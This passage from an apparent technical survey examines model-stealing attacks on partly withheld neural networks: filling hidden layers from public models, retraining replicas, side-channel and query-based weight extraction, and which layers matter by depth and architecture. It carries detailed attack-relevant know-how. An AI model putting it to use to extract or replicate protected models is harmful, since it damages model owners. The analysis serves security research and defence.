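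For layers that do change, the evidence is mostly indirect. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker lost 5 to 6 percentage points on average when the last layer or the first four were replaced with public ones, far less than when it started from the public model for every layer. Fine-tuning had clearly changed these classifiers a lot, but little of the change depended on any one small group of layers. The attacks on scrambled weights also worked by matching columns or filters to those of the public model, so fine-tuning must have left most of them recognisable.

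Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TensorShield*, made the comparison with the public model part of their rule for choosing what to protect. They score each weight tensor (roughly, each matrix or set of filters) during training as

importance × (1 − cos(a_target, a_public)).

The importance term estimates how much recent changes to the tensor's weights affected the training loss. The vectors a_target and a_public are heat maps showing which parts of a picture matter to each model's decision at that tensor. If the two maps are the same, the cosine is 1 and the score is zero, however important the tensor is.

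In a ResNet18 fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the maps differed noticeably at the start of the first, second and third stages of the network, so fine-tuning had changed more than the last few layers. Sun and colleagues concluded that the tensors worth protecting can be at any depth, and that the right set depends on the model and the data.

With the chosen tensors protected, replicas were on average only 1.03 times as accurate as those built with everything withheld. This is much better than Zhang and colleagues found for any of the five older schemes against a similar attacker who also used a public model. But Sun and colleagues chose the tensors by simulating that attack and adding protection until it failed, so the result doesn't show how well the choice works against a different attack. Their target models were also less accurate, with ResNet18 scoring 86.71% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.91%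 in the earlier study.

Neither the heat maps nor the earlier attacks measure how far each layer's weights moved. An owner could measure this by dividing the size of Δ by the size of W₀ for each layer. A more informative test would be to put each public layer back into the fine-tuned model, one at a time, and see how much worse the model gets, because a small change in the weights can matter a lot if it lies in a direction that later layers depend on.

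### Two models with the same layers withheld

Suppose two companies each deploy a language model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, about the size of Llama2-7B. Both keep the first two layers, about 400 million weights, inside a TEE. The first company fine-tuned an open-weight model, while the second trained its model from scratch and never published any version.

The thief of the first model begins by identifying its base model. *Last One Standing* (2023) treats it as reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the base, because different base models perform in recognisably different ways. Here the thief can identify it without studying the model's behaviour, by comparing the 30 available layers of weights with those of public models. The thief then copies the base's first two layers into the gap, along with its token vectors if those are missing too, and has a complete replica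 before sending any queries.

The copy's quality depends on how much fine-tuning changed those two layers. If it performs badly, the thief can train the two layers on the target's outputs, or on the vectors that the TEE passes to the third layer. This is much easier than SEM's task, because the layers already do nearly the right thing. The company has in effect withheld only the changes that fine-tuning made to two layers, since the thief has the fine-tuned version of the other 30.

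The thief of the second model finds no public model with matching weights. There are then three main options:

- Fill the gap with random weights and train. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues this got nowhere, even with 500,000 examples.
- Take the front of an unrelated public model that uses the same tokeniser, and fit a connector to the vectors that the third layer receives. A linear connector between vectors of this length has about 17 million weights, far fewer than the 400 million in the missing layers. If those vectors are hidden, the thief can instead train the connector through the exposed layers, using the target's outputs.
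- Give up on the exposed layers and train a public model on the target's outputs, which is ordinary distillation.

Stitching is worthwhile only if it beats the last option. It is most likely to do so when the secret model is much better than any public one, because its 30 exposed layers then contain something the thief can't get elsewhere. But that is also when the borrowed early layers may be the weak point, as in the joined Gemma models.

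So withholding two early layers probably protects the second company much better than the first. The evidence for the second company is limited because Huang and colleagues tried only the first option.

### The missing experiment

The obvious experiment would repeat SOLID's test and change only what replaces the withheld layers. Huang and colleagues have released their code, and Llama2-7B-chat would be a convenient target because its base model is public. The first run would use random weights, as SOLID did. The second would use the matching layers of the Llama 2 base model. The third would use the early layers of an independently trained model with the same tokeniser, such as the small open model TinyLlama, plus a connector. Each run should withhold the same number of layers at the beginning and at the end, and train the replica in the same way.

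It would also need a control in which the public model learns from the same outputs without any of the exposed layers. Otherwise, a good replica's performance might come entirely from the public model. Tests with written answers would be the most useful, since a model can't score points on them by guessing.

Anyone could run a rough test without training by recomputing SOLID's distillation difficulty score for Llama2-7B-chat with the base model's first layer in place of the chat model's own. The loss would probably be close to that of the intact model, which would mean that keeping this layer secret gives a fine-tuned model almost no protection.

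There may be no published run of the full experiment. *TransLinkGuard* comes closest, but it is hard to use as evidence because it is unclear how the gap was filled. The run with an unrelated model would be the most informative, because its result is the hardest to predict. If the stitched replica also did no better than guessing after training, the case for withholding early layers would be much stronger for models trained in secret. If it recovered most of the target's ability and clearly beat the control, the advantage of withholding early layers would turn out to come mainly from filling the gap with random weights.

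## How depth and architecture change which layers matter

Attackers who all fill the gap with random weights still get different results on different models, so the way they fill it can't explain all of the variation. Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2 each have 32 layers. In Llama2-7B, withholding almost any single layer in the first half protects the model about as well as withholding the whole model. In Mistral-7B, this holds for layers well into the second half, but in Phi-2 it holds only for the first two. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, the middle layers are the hardest to replace.

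Many more studies examine which layers can be removed from a network, usually to make it smaller. They cover more models than the stealing attacks do, but they don't all define an important layer the same way.

### Three tests of importance

In a network with residual connections, each block adds something to the vector it receives:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

There are three common ways to test how much block l matters:

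- Deletion. Leave out fₗ, so that the vector passes through unchanged, and run the network.
- Reset. Give the block random weights, or the weights it had before training, and run the network.
- Retraining. Replace the block's weights, then train the network before running it.

Huang and colleagues get their distillation ratio from a retraining test and their distillation difficulty score from a reset test. Only the retraining test resembles a stealing attack.

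A layer can be vital to the running model and still be easy to relearn. The output layer is the clearest example. Resetting it to random weights leaves a classifier guessing, but an attacker who knows the features going into the layer can easily solve for its weights. The damage from a reset therefore shows how much the network depends on having the right weights, but not how hard it is to find weights that work.

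Huang and colleagues report in their appendix that putting random weights in the second-to-last layer of the language model Mistral-7B raised its loss to 8.53, fairly close to the 11.20 of a completely random model. But after retraining, the replica reached 64% of the target's average score, compared with 26% when the attacker had none of the layers.

Deleting a layer gives an owner more definite evidence, but only when the model works just as well without it. Withholding that layer then protects nothing, because an attacker can leave it out too. If the model breaks, the layer may still be easy to replace.

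### Resetting layers in image networks

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained image classifiers and then reset one layer at a time, without further training. They either restored the layer's initial random weights or drew new ones from the same distribution.

The simplest example was a network for recognising handwritten digits, with three layers of 256 neurons and an output layer. Replacing any layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced the network to guessing. Restoring a layer's original random weights did so only for the first layer and did little harm in the others. How far a layer's weights had moved during training didn't predict whether it could be reset.

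The two kinds of random weights probably have different effects because later layers learned to use features in the order and scale that the starting weights produced, and new random weights produce different features. An attacker who knew the random seed could regenerate the starting weights, so an owner who withholds layers should keep the seed secret too.

The late layers became easier to reset as the network got wider, and harder when the task changed from digits to CIFAR-10 photographs. VGG networks, which have no residual connections, showed a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, with sensitive early layers and late layers that could be reset to their starting values.

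In residual networks (ResNets), the sensitive layers were spread throughout the network. A ResNet's blocks are grouped into stages. Most blocks add their output to an unchanged copy of their input, but the first block of each stage changes the size of the features, so it can't pass on an exact copy. These first blocks were sensitive, but many of the others weren't, even when their weights were replaced with new random ones.

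The table gives error rates in percent. The changes tested in the last three columns exclude the first block of each stage. "One block reset" is the average error rate when one of the other blocks is returned to its starting weights after training. For the last two columns, Zhang, Bengio and Singer froze or removed all of these other blocks before training.

| Network and task | Intact | One block reset | Blocks frozen at random weights | Blocks removed |
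|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

A single block mattered less in the deeper network. On CIFAR-10, a network could learn the task nearly as well without most of its blocks, but on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, removing most blocks lowered ResNet152's accuracy by almost ten percentage points. So whether a network needs a layer depends on the task as well as the architecture.

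Layers that are individually dispensable may not be dispensable together. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all the individually dispensable blocks in trained ResNets at once, the deeper networks failed. Resetting only every second one did much less damage. An owner therefore can't predict the effect of withholding eight layers by adding up eight single-layer results.

### Removing blocks from language models

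Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, ran deletion tests on seven language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from the residual formula. Applying it at every block gives

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_L₋₁(x_L₋₁),

so the final vector is the starting vector plus one contribution from each of the L blocks. If a block contributes little, removing it should change little. Removing it also changes the input to every later block, however, so they expected early deletions to do more damage.

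To find removable blocks, they compared the vectors x and y before and after a run of n blocks, using the angular distance

d(x, y) = (1/π) arccos(x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖)).

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is about 0.09. Gromov and colleagues removed the run of blocks with the smallest distance, then "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. The smallest distances were mostly in the later part of the model, although the last block usually changed the vector a lot.

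MMLU scores stayed fairly steady as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Llama-2-70B could lose roughly 40 of its 80 layers before the drop. ShortGPT, another deletion method from 2024, gave similar results. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that ShortGPT kept up to 85% of a model's accuracy after removing 20% to 30% of the layers.

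A simpler version of the experiment is more useful for thinking about theft. Gromov and colleagues removed late blocks from Llama-2-70B but kept the final one. Scores quickly fell to near guessing without healing, but with it they were almost as good as under the more careful method. The model depended on these late blocks, but a little training made up for losing them, at least on multiple-choice tests.

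This also suggests a third way to fill the gap, besides random weights and a public model's layers. An attacker could set the missing block's output matrices to zero, so that it adds nothing to the vector at first, and train from there. Huang and colleagues always started from a random block, which adds noise to the vector and may have made their attacks on middle and late layers weaker than necessary. It is less clear whether a zero start would help with the first layer, since early blocks usually change the vector more.

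### Multi-step reasoning fails first

MMLU scores understate the damage from deleting layers. In Llama-2-70B, scores on the GSM8K maths problems and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. The model's loss on ordinary web text also rose steadily.

Gromov and colleagues considered whether late layers matter for reasoning or whether damage builds up when a model has to write many tokens before answering. When they had the pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU, the scores again stayed steady, so long answers alone don't seem to be the problem. Scores on HellaSwag fell even though it requires no written answer. The researchers concluded that early layers probably store much of the knowledge and late layers do more of the reasoning.

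Wang and colleagues tested two newer models that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B. They removed one to three layers, using three methods, and let the models reason for up to 8,192 tokens. The tests were MATH500 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and AIME24 (the 30 problems from a 2024 American maths competition).

Removing one layer made s1.1-7B much worse, and removing two stopped it from benefiting from longer thinking. Qwen3-8B was less affected by losing one layer but broke down after losing two or three, although its MMLU score fell only gradually as more layers were removed.

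The paper gives conflicting accounts of how removing one layer affected Qwen3-8B on AIME24. The introduction describes a collapse, but the main results describe a model that mostly still works. A later experiment supports the milder account. With the longest reasoning budget, the model still solved about 43% to 48% of the problems, averaged over the three removal methods.

Models with layers removed often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a response as looping if it repeated the same 30-token sequence at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, 10% of responses looped with all layers in place, 40% with one layer removed by ShortGPT's method, and 100% with two removed.

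Fine-tuning on up to 10,000 worked examples nearly eliminated the loops. In s1.1-7B, it also returned checking and backtracking to about their original frequency. But neither model regained its original accuracy, and the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B fell further behind the original the longer both were allowed to think. A stolen model repaired this way could appear to reason properly while getting many more answers wrong. Wang and colleagues don't rule out that training on far more data would fix the problem.

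Long problems might be so sensitive because small error rates compound over many steps. If a solution needs 1,000 correct steps and the model gets each one right 99.9% of the time, it succeeds about 37% of the time. At 99.7% per step, it succeeds about 5% of the time. The same change would hardly affect accuracy on a question that needs one step. Real models can correct mistakes, so the effect should be less extreme, but a model that has lost a layer may also be worse at correcting them.

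These experiments weren't stealing attacks, since no one replaced the missing layers and the models trained on general text or worked examples instead of the original model's outputs. But they are a good reason not to judge a replica by MMLU alone.

### Where protection changes with depth

Huang and colleagues came closest to mapping how much each layer matters. They withheld a small set of layers at one position, ran the FT-all attack from random weights, and repeated this at other positions. Each set contained one layer for Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B and two for the other models. The table shows the replica's average score as a percentage of the target's.

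| Position of the withheld set | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-2 | Phi-1.5 | OPT-350M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.8 | 26.4 | 29.2 | 35.0 | 88.8 |
| A quarter of the way | 30.0 | 27.0 | 71.0 | 69.1 | 81.4 |
| Halfway | 36.9 | 28.8 | 72.5 | 76.8 | 84.6 |
| Three quarters | 68.9 | 42.1 | 77.2 | 84.3 | 90.2 |
| At or next to the end | 86.2 | 64.1 | 87.9 | 89.6 | 85.4 |
| Everything withheld | 31.4 | 26.1 | 25.6 | 33.8 | 61.1 |

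In Llama2-7B, every layer tested up to layer 14 (counting from zero) gave about as much protection as withholding everything, and protection declined steadily after that. In Mistral-7B, the clear change came at layer 24. It came much earlier in Phi-2 and Phi-1.5. In both models, withholding the first two layers left the replica close to guessing, but withholding the next two instead let it reach 56% of the target's score.

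The number of layers can't explain this, since three of these models have 32 layers and change at very different depths. The two Phi models run the attention and feed-forward parts of each block in parallel, whereas Llama and Mistral run one after the other. Both Phi models were also trained heavily on synthetic text. The experiment can't show whether either of these similarities, or something else, is the reason.

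#### The exception of OPT-350M

Withholding the fourth or fifth of OPT-350M's twelve pairs of layers protected the model best, leaving the replica with about 81% of the target's score. Withholding the first pair left it with 89%, and withholding the last left it with 85%.

These percentages need some correction because OPT-350M is a weak model. It scores 26.05% on MMLU, barely above guessing, and a replica with everything withheld already reaches 61% of OPT-350M's average score. If that replica counts as 0 and the target as 100, withholding the best middle pair leaves the attacker with about 52 and withholding the worst pair leaves about 78, so no pair protected the model well.

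The distillation difficulty score failed badly here. It was highest for the second pair, at 9.32, so this pair should have been the hardest to replace. After retraining, it was the easiest, with the replica reaching 91% of the target's score. This result illustrates the difference between a reset test and a retraining test.

The score may have failed on OPT-350M because the model is small. Shallowness alone can't explain the failure, because Phi-1.5 also has 24 layers and its first pair was by far the hardest to replace.

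#### Different abilities change at different depths

The average also hides large differences between abilities. These are the scores of the Llama2-7B replicas on three tests, in percent.

| Withheld layer | MMLU | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 27.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 43.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| 24 | 49.7 | 15.7 | 0.8 |
| 26 | 50.0 | 18.0 | 8.4 |
| 30 | 50.6 | 42.3 | 15.8 |
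| None (the target) | 45.8 | 57.2 | 20.2 |

On MMLU, protection ends between layers 14 and 16, but on maths it lasts until about layer 26. The contrast is greater for Phi-2. By the average, only withholding the first layer pair protected the model, but on GSM8K, withholding any of the first 13 of its 16 pairs kept the replica at or below 17.3%, compared with the target's 57.8%.

This fits what Gromov and Wang found about reasoning, but it complicates the idea that early layers hold the knowledge. TriviaQA tests factual recall rather than reasoning, and scores on it also stayed low when a fairly late layer was missing. One possible explanation is that picking the right answer from a list requires less of the model than producing it.

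The attacker's training data may explain some of the pattern, since it included MMLU-style questions but no maths dataset. Training on this mixture can't have destroyed the maths ability, because the Phi-2 replica still scored 49.8% on GSM8K when only the last pair of layers was missing. But an attacker with plenty of maths examples might have relearned the earlier layers better.

### How errors grow or fade

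Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a bad layer ruins one network but hardly affects another, but they have tested few of them in model-stealing attacks.

The best-supported reason is that residual connections carry information past a damaged block. In the ResNets, blocks that passed on an exact copy of their input often tolerated random weights, while blocks that couldn't were sensitive to them. The comparison is imperfect because the sensitive blocks also changed the size of the features. Zhang, Bengio and Singer offer the residual connection only as a possible explanation.

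Residual connections alone can't protect a network from a damaged block, since every block in Llama2-7B has one and a random first layer still ruins the model. The effect depends on how much the damaged block adds relative to the vector that bypasses it. If the incoming vector has length 10 and the block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles, the direction changes by about 6 degrees. If the lengths are swapped, it changes by about 84 degrees, and little of the original direction remains.

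#### Normalisation

Normalisation may explain why late blocks tend to add relatively little. Llama, Mistral and Phi models rescale the vector to a standard size before each block reads it, but leave the original unscaled on the residual path:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(Norm(xₗ)).

The size of what a block adds therefore doesn't automatically grow with the size of x. Suppose each block adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction. After n blocks, the total has a length of about √n. The second block adds its vector to a total of length 1, but the 26th adds its vector to a total of length about 5, so the 26th changes the total's direction much less.

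Wang and colleagues describe earlier work on a "curse of depth", in which the growing size of the vectors pushes deep layers towards passing on their input almost unchanged. Gromov and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In most of the models they tested, the angular distances were small in late layers, meaning that those layers changed the vector less. Whether this makes late layers easier for a thief to replace is still a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the normalisation and repeated the attack.

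OPT-350M could provide a clue. Unlike the other OPT models, it normalises after adding the block's output:

xₗ₊₁ = Norm(xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)).

OPT-350M normalises after each block, which stops the vector from growing, so late blocks needn't have a smaller effect than early ones. This might be why OPT-350M behaves so differently, although it doesn't explain why the first pair was easy to replace. The smaller OPT-125M normalises before each block, as Llama does. If OPT-125M also turned out to be hardest to copy without its middle layers, small size would be the better explanation.

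#### Amplification

The number of blocks after a layer can't alone determine how much that layer matters. The transition-layer theorem and Gromov and colleagues' expectation about early deletions both rest on the plausible idea that an early error has more chances to grow because it passes through more blocks. But when Phi-2 was missing its second pair of layers, the replica still regained more than half of the target's score, even though 28 layers came after the gap. Mistral-7B had only nine layers after its missing layer 22, yet the replica scored 32%, not far above the 26% it got with everything withheld.

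Errors could grow at different rates in different models. Checking this would require measuring the error at each layer, relative to the size of the vector, in several models. We can't answer this from the theorem because its threshold depends on a quantity that Huang and colleagues didn't estimate for any of these models.

#### Damping

Some steps remove errors. If the correct input to a ReLU is −2 and the replica computes −3, the ReLU outputs zero for both and the error disappears. Rounding can also remove errors. In the 16-bit format that Qaiss and colleagues simulated, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so a much smaller error can vanish.

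Researchers tracked errors through a small convolutional network whose weights they had recovered imperfectly. ReLU steps and batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using stored averages, made errors less common. Each of their outputs depends on one input and can lose that input's error. Convolutions and max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, made errors more common. Each of their outputs depends on many inputs and can pick up an error from any of them.

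These simulations show that a network can damp small errors, but not that it can absorb the error from a completely random layer. They also measure how often values were wrong but not by how much, so a network could have fewer but larger errors. Language models mostly use smooth functions instead of ReLU, which shrink large negative values towards zero without making them exactly zero, so they should remove fewer errors completely.

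### Mixture-of-experts and frontier models

None of these studies tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which a block contains many feed-forward networks, or experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. This design could change the results in either direction.

Withholding one block of a mixture-of-experts model would hide many more weights than in an ordinary model with the same amount of computation per token. Each expert would also receive only some of the attacker's training tokens, which might make it harder to relearn. An early error could send a token to the wrong expert in a later layer, changing the computation abruptly rather than gradually. But if several experts do similar work, an attacker might not need to copy all of them. An owner could also withhold only the routers, which would take few resources because routers have few weights. However, a router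 is a simple function, so an attacker might easily relearn it from the features going into it.

The layer-by-layer attacks have also been run only on models with up to seven billion parameters. For Llama2-70B, Huang and colleagues tried small withheld sets only at the two ends, so these experiments don't show where its protection changes. Neither they nor the deletion studies tested a current frontier model. The models that reason at length, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, have undergone deletion tests but not a stealing attack with withheld layers. That attack, with long problems as the test, would be the most useful one to run for an owner whose model is valuable mainly because it can solve such problems.

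## What a partial leak of the parameters is worth to an attacker

In most of the attacks so far, the owner exposed most of the layers and withheld a few. Someone who reads weights off a device, or works them out by querying the model, starts with none and often has to stop before getting them all. This attacker needs to know which weights are easiest to get and how much training they save.

### Why power analysis starts at the input

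A processor's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it is handling, so an attacker who knows the input to a multiplication can test guesses for the weight against recordings of the power. The first layer's inputs are the pixels the attacker supplied. The second layer's inputs are the first layer's outputs, which the attacker can calculate only after recovering the first layer's weights. The attacker therefore has to recover the layers in order.

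In the easiest case, an attacker can recover a weight exactly from a few hundred recordings. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered all 32 bits of the first weight in a toy network with 67 weights. The attack succeeded 99% of the time with 171 recordings and every time with 263 or more. But the chip was a simple microcontroller, and the researchers had first made 50,000 practice recordings on the same board with weights they knew.

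Qaiss and colleagues tried to recover whole networks from simulated recordings without any noise, which gives the attacker a large advantage. The table shows how many recordings they needed to make a replica about as accurate as each of the three target networks, all of which classify CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Target | Layers | Weights | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
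| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

By comparison, fewer than ten noise-free recordings reveal the key of AES, a standard cipher.

Depth seems to matter more than size, since VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights. The attempt on ResNet-18 with 200,000 recordings failed at the second-to-last layer, after about 2,400 hours of GPU time, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

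Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of recordings grows exponentially with depth. The evidence for an exact rate is weak, because they tested only three networks and have only a lower limit for the deepest. Within VGG-11, the number required roughly doubled with each layer from the second to the fifth, where it reached 5,000. At that rate, the eleventh layer would have needed about 320,000 recordings, but 20,000 were enough for a working replica of the whole network, partly because a late layer can tolerate many wrong weights. In VGG-11's second-to-last layer, some inputs were always zero, so the attacker couldn't recover the weights attached to them and didn't need to.

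Weights in deeper layers are harder to recover because their inputs vary less. A classifier gradually discards differences between pictures that don't affect the answer. When a weight's inputs hardly change from one picture to the next, several guesses for the weight fit the recordings equally well. Real photographs worked much better than random pixels in this attack, probably because they produce more varied features in the late layers.

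The last layer was an exception. In the eight-layer network, errors there disappeared quickly as the number of recordings grew, while the layer before it stayed difficult. However, the attack sometimes reversed the sign of every last-layer weight for one class. The replica then consistently got that class wrong, but a few labelled pictures were enough to detect and correct the mistake.

Noise in the recordings greatly increases the number an attacker needs. When Qaiss and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the recordings of the eight-layer network, the number needed rose from 5,000 to about 200,000, and doubling the noise doubled that number. They estimated that a realistic noise level is about 200 times the amount they first added, because that level reproduced the success rate of an earlier attack on a real graphics processor. At that level, 12.24 million recordings of EfficientNet-B0,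 another image classifier, revealed only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.7% of the second's.

Requiring exact matches is a strict test, since a replica can work with slightly wrong weights, and the noise estimate is indirect. But Qaiss and colleagues found that an attempt to recover the whole network would fail even with much less noise. So an attacker who measures a graphics processor's power consumption can currently expect to recover part of the first layer and little else.

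### Retraining the layers that didn't leak

An attacker who can read only the first few layers can still use them to build a replica. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered, put random weights in the rest, and trained the network on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures until it came within 1.1 percentage points of the target's accuracy. In all three networks, the replica needed substantially fewer pictures when more layers had leaked. It was also better for designing pictures that fool the target, although this advantage shrank as more layers were retrained.

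This is direct evidence that an attacker who has stolen early layers needs less training data, but it doesn't show that early layers reduce the need more than late ones would. The attack always starts at the input, so the experiment varied only how many layers the attacker had. The experiment also used the pictures' correct labels instead of the target's answers, so the result is more about copying the target's accuracy than its individual mistakes.

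The saving is relative to training from scratch, which is a weak baseline. Versions of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet are free to download, and Yosinski and colleagues found that the first two layers of one image network work almost perfectly in another. The value of stolen layers is therefore only what they save beyond what public layers would. For the first layer or two, this could be close to nothing. If so, the layers that are easiest to read from a chip are also the least useful to steal, at least in image networks. Adding a public model to the experiment as a second starting point would show at what point the stolen layers start to help more than public ones.

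### Peeling off layers with queries

Attacks that use only queries also tend to work from the input towards the output. The best-known example is the 2020 attack by Carlini and colleagues on ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron switches on when its input rises above zero, which causes a small kink in the network's output. Attackers can use these kinks to recover the weights going into each neuron, up to a multiplier. Once they know the first layer, they can account for its effect and go on to the next.

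A network with about 100,000 weights and one hidden layer took about three million queries. The deepest network in the study had three hidden layers but only 1,110 weights, and took about 230,000 queries. The attacker had to know the architecture and be able to choose any input and see the full output in 64-bit precision.

According to *Navigating the Deep* (2025), earlier attempts to recover weights this way had reached three layers at most. In deeper layers, the attacker often has too few equations to determine a neuron's weights, and kinks caused by later layers get mixed in with those from the layer under attack. The paper proposes a fix for each problem and reports better recovery of a fourth layer.

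Attackers who see only labels have a harder task. In the attacks that *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) considers, recovering a layer again requires the weights of all the earlier ones. The paper found that the number of queries needed to recover some unusual neurons grows exponentially with depth. If a neuron almost never switches, for example, the attacker may have to try a huge number of inputs to see it switch even once.

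*A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024; final version 2026) gets around much of this by combining labels with electromagnetic measurements of the chip. The measurements indicate whether a neuron is on or off. The paper's results for three CIFAR-10 classifiers follow.

| Target | Layers | Parameters | Queries | Fidelity |
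|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 5 | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Wider fully connected network | 4 | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNet | 12 | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

The figures hold only if one measurement always reveals a neuron's state correctly. In practice, a single measurement was right 85.9% of the time, and the attacker needed 13 repetitions to reach 99.9%. A real attack would therefore take many more measurements than the table lists.

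#### Where the remaining error was

MobileNet had the lowest fidelity of the three, and nearly all of the lost fidelity came from its last layer. When Coqueret and colleagues joined their eleven extracted layers to the target's true last layer, fidelity rose from 88.4% to 99.56%, which removed about 96% of the disagreements.

Across the eleven copied layers, the largest error in any weight grew from about 0.000002 in the first to 0.05 in the last. These errors hardly affected the answers, which fits the evidence that convolutional networks can damp small errors.

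Having the true last layer helped the attack by Coqueret and colleagues a lot because their method for replacing it was poor. This doesn't show that last layers are especially hard to steal. No ReLU follows the last layer, so it has no kinks to find, and they trained a replacement on the labels that the target gave to random inputs. Real photographs would probably have worked better, and an attacker who could see the logits could have solved for the layer with least squares.

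The early layers were worth even more. A network of the same design trained from scratch on the same queries reached a fidelity of only 21.1%, because labels for random inputs teach a network very little about photographs. With eleven accurate layers underneath, the same sort of data was enough to train a fairly good last layer. (The comparison slightly exaggerates the value of the queries, since only the extraction attack also used electromagnetic measurements.)

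Coqueret and colleagues also found that attackers recover deeper layers less accurately because errors carry over from earlier layers, not because the deeper layers are harder to extract in themselves. In the five-layer network, the errors grew at every layer when the attacker relied on copies of the earlier layers. When the researchers supplied the earlier layers exactly, the attacker recovered the second, third and fourth layers more accurately than the first.

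An owner who releases the early layers and withholds later ones gives the attacker exact copies of layers that would otherwise be a source of error, so the attacker can start at the first withheld layer. The same is true of attacks that use power analysis, though the lack of variety in late features would still be a problem there.

### Stealing a single feed-forward part

An attacker can't use kinks against most transformers, because their feed-forward blocks use smooth activation functions. Two studies from 2026 use the curvature of the output instead. Both recover a single feed-forward block without working through the layers before it.

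Hasan and Vassilev attacked small vision transformers for CIFAR-10, with four blocks and vectors of 64 numbers. Each feed-forward part had about 16,600 parameters. Recovering the directions of its first-layer weights took 8,193 queries, and fitting the other parameters took another 12,000. The classifier with the substitute in place agreed with the original on more than 92% of pictures. Its accuracy fell by 1.24 percentage points for one smooth function and 0.57 for another.

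A network with residual connections may work fairly well even with one feed-forward part missing. The better it works without that part, the less an attacker can conclude about the quality of a substitute from how closely the network containing it agrees with the original.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, attacked the gated design that many current language models use:

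y = W_o(σ(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x)).

Two matrices, W_g and W_u, each multiply the vector x. A smooth function σ turns the first result into a set of gates, and ⊙ multiplies each gate by the matching number in the second result. The matrix W_o then turns these products into the output. Multiplying the gates by the second result mixes two sets of unknown weights, so attacks designed for the simpler feed-forward part don't apply directly.

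Shi and Fu tested six of the feed-forward parts in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, one at a time. For 128 of the 1,024 outputs, they recovered how each output depends on all 1,024 inputs, with a median error below 0.001%. The longest runs took 28.5 million queries to a single feed-forward part. They also recovered a complete feed-forward part of Gemma 3 1B, with a median error of about 0.5%.

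This accuracy depended on running the target in 64-bit arithmetic. Language models normally use 16-bit formats, which round away many of the small differences the attack relies on. In a smaller test with Qwen running in a 16-bit format, the median error was 4.6%, and only 2.2% of the recovered weights were exactly right. A feed-forward part with that much error might still be useful, especially as a starting point for training, but the study didn't test its copies inside a language model.

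#### When an attacker would have this access

Both attacks need very strong access, because the attacker must be able to send any vector straight into the feed-forward part and read the raw vector that comes out. A normal interface accepts text and returns tokens or probabilities, so other parts of the model transform the data before it reaches the feed-forward part and after it leaves. Shi and Fu say that they haven't attacked a model through its public interface, and that nobody knows how to work out the necessary vectors from a model's final outputs.

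Hasan and Vassilev point out that split deployments, in which different machines run different parts of a model, may provide this access. Whether they do depends on where the owner splits the model. Suppose a TEE holds only the feed-forward part of one block, and the customer's graphics processor runs everything else. If the vectors pass between them unprotected, the customer can replace the normal input with any vector and read the output, as the attacks assume.

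If the TEE holds whole blocks, the feed-forward parts sit behind attention and normalisation. Normalisation adds curvature of its own, which Hasan and Vassilev's attack would have to separate out, and neither study deals with attention. The position of the withheld blocks matters too:

- At the start of the model, the attacker can see the vectors that come out. But if the TEE also holds the token vectors, the attacker can only send in tokens.
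- At the end, the attacker can send in any vector but sees only logits or tokens.
- In the middle, the attacker controls the input and sees the output.

So a withheld block in the middle has the most exposed inputs and outputs, even in models where the block would be hard to relearn by ordinary training. Masking these vectors, as TEESlice does, hides them from the graphics processor. To block the attack, the TEE would also have to reject vectors that the customer has tampered with.

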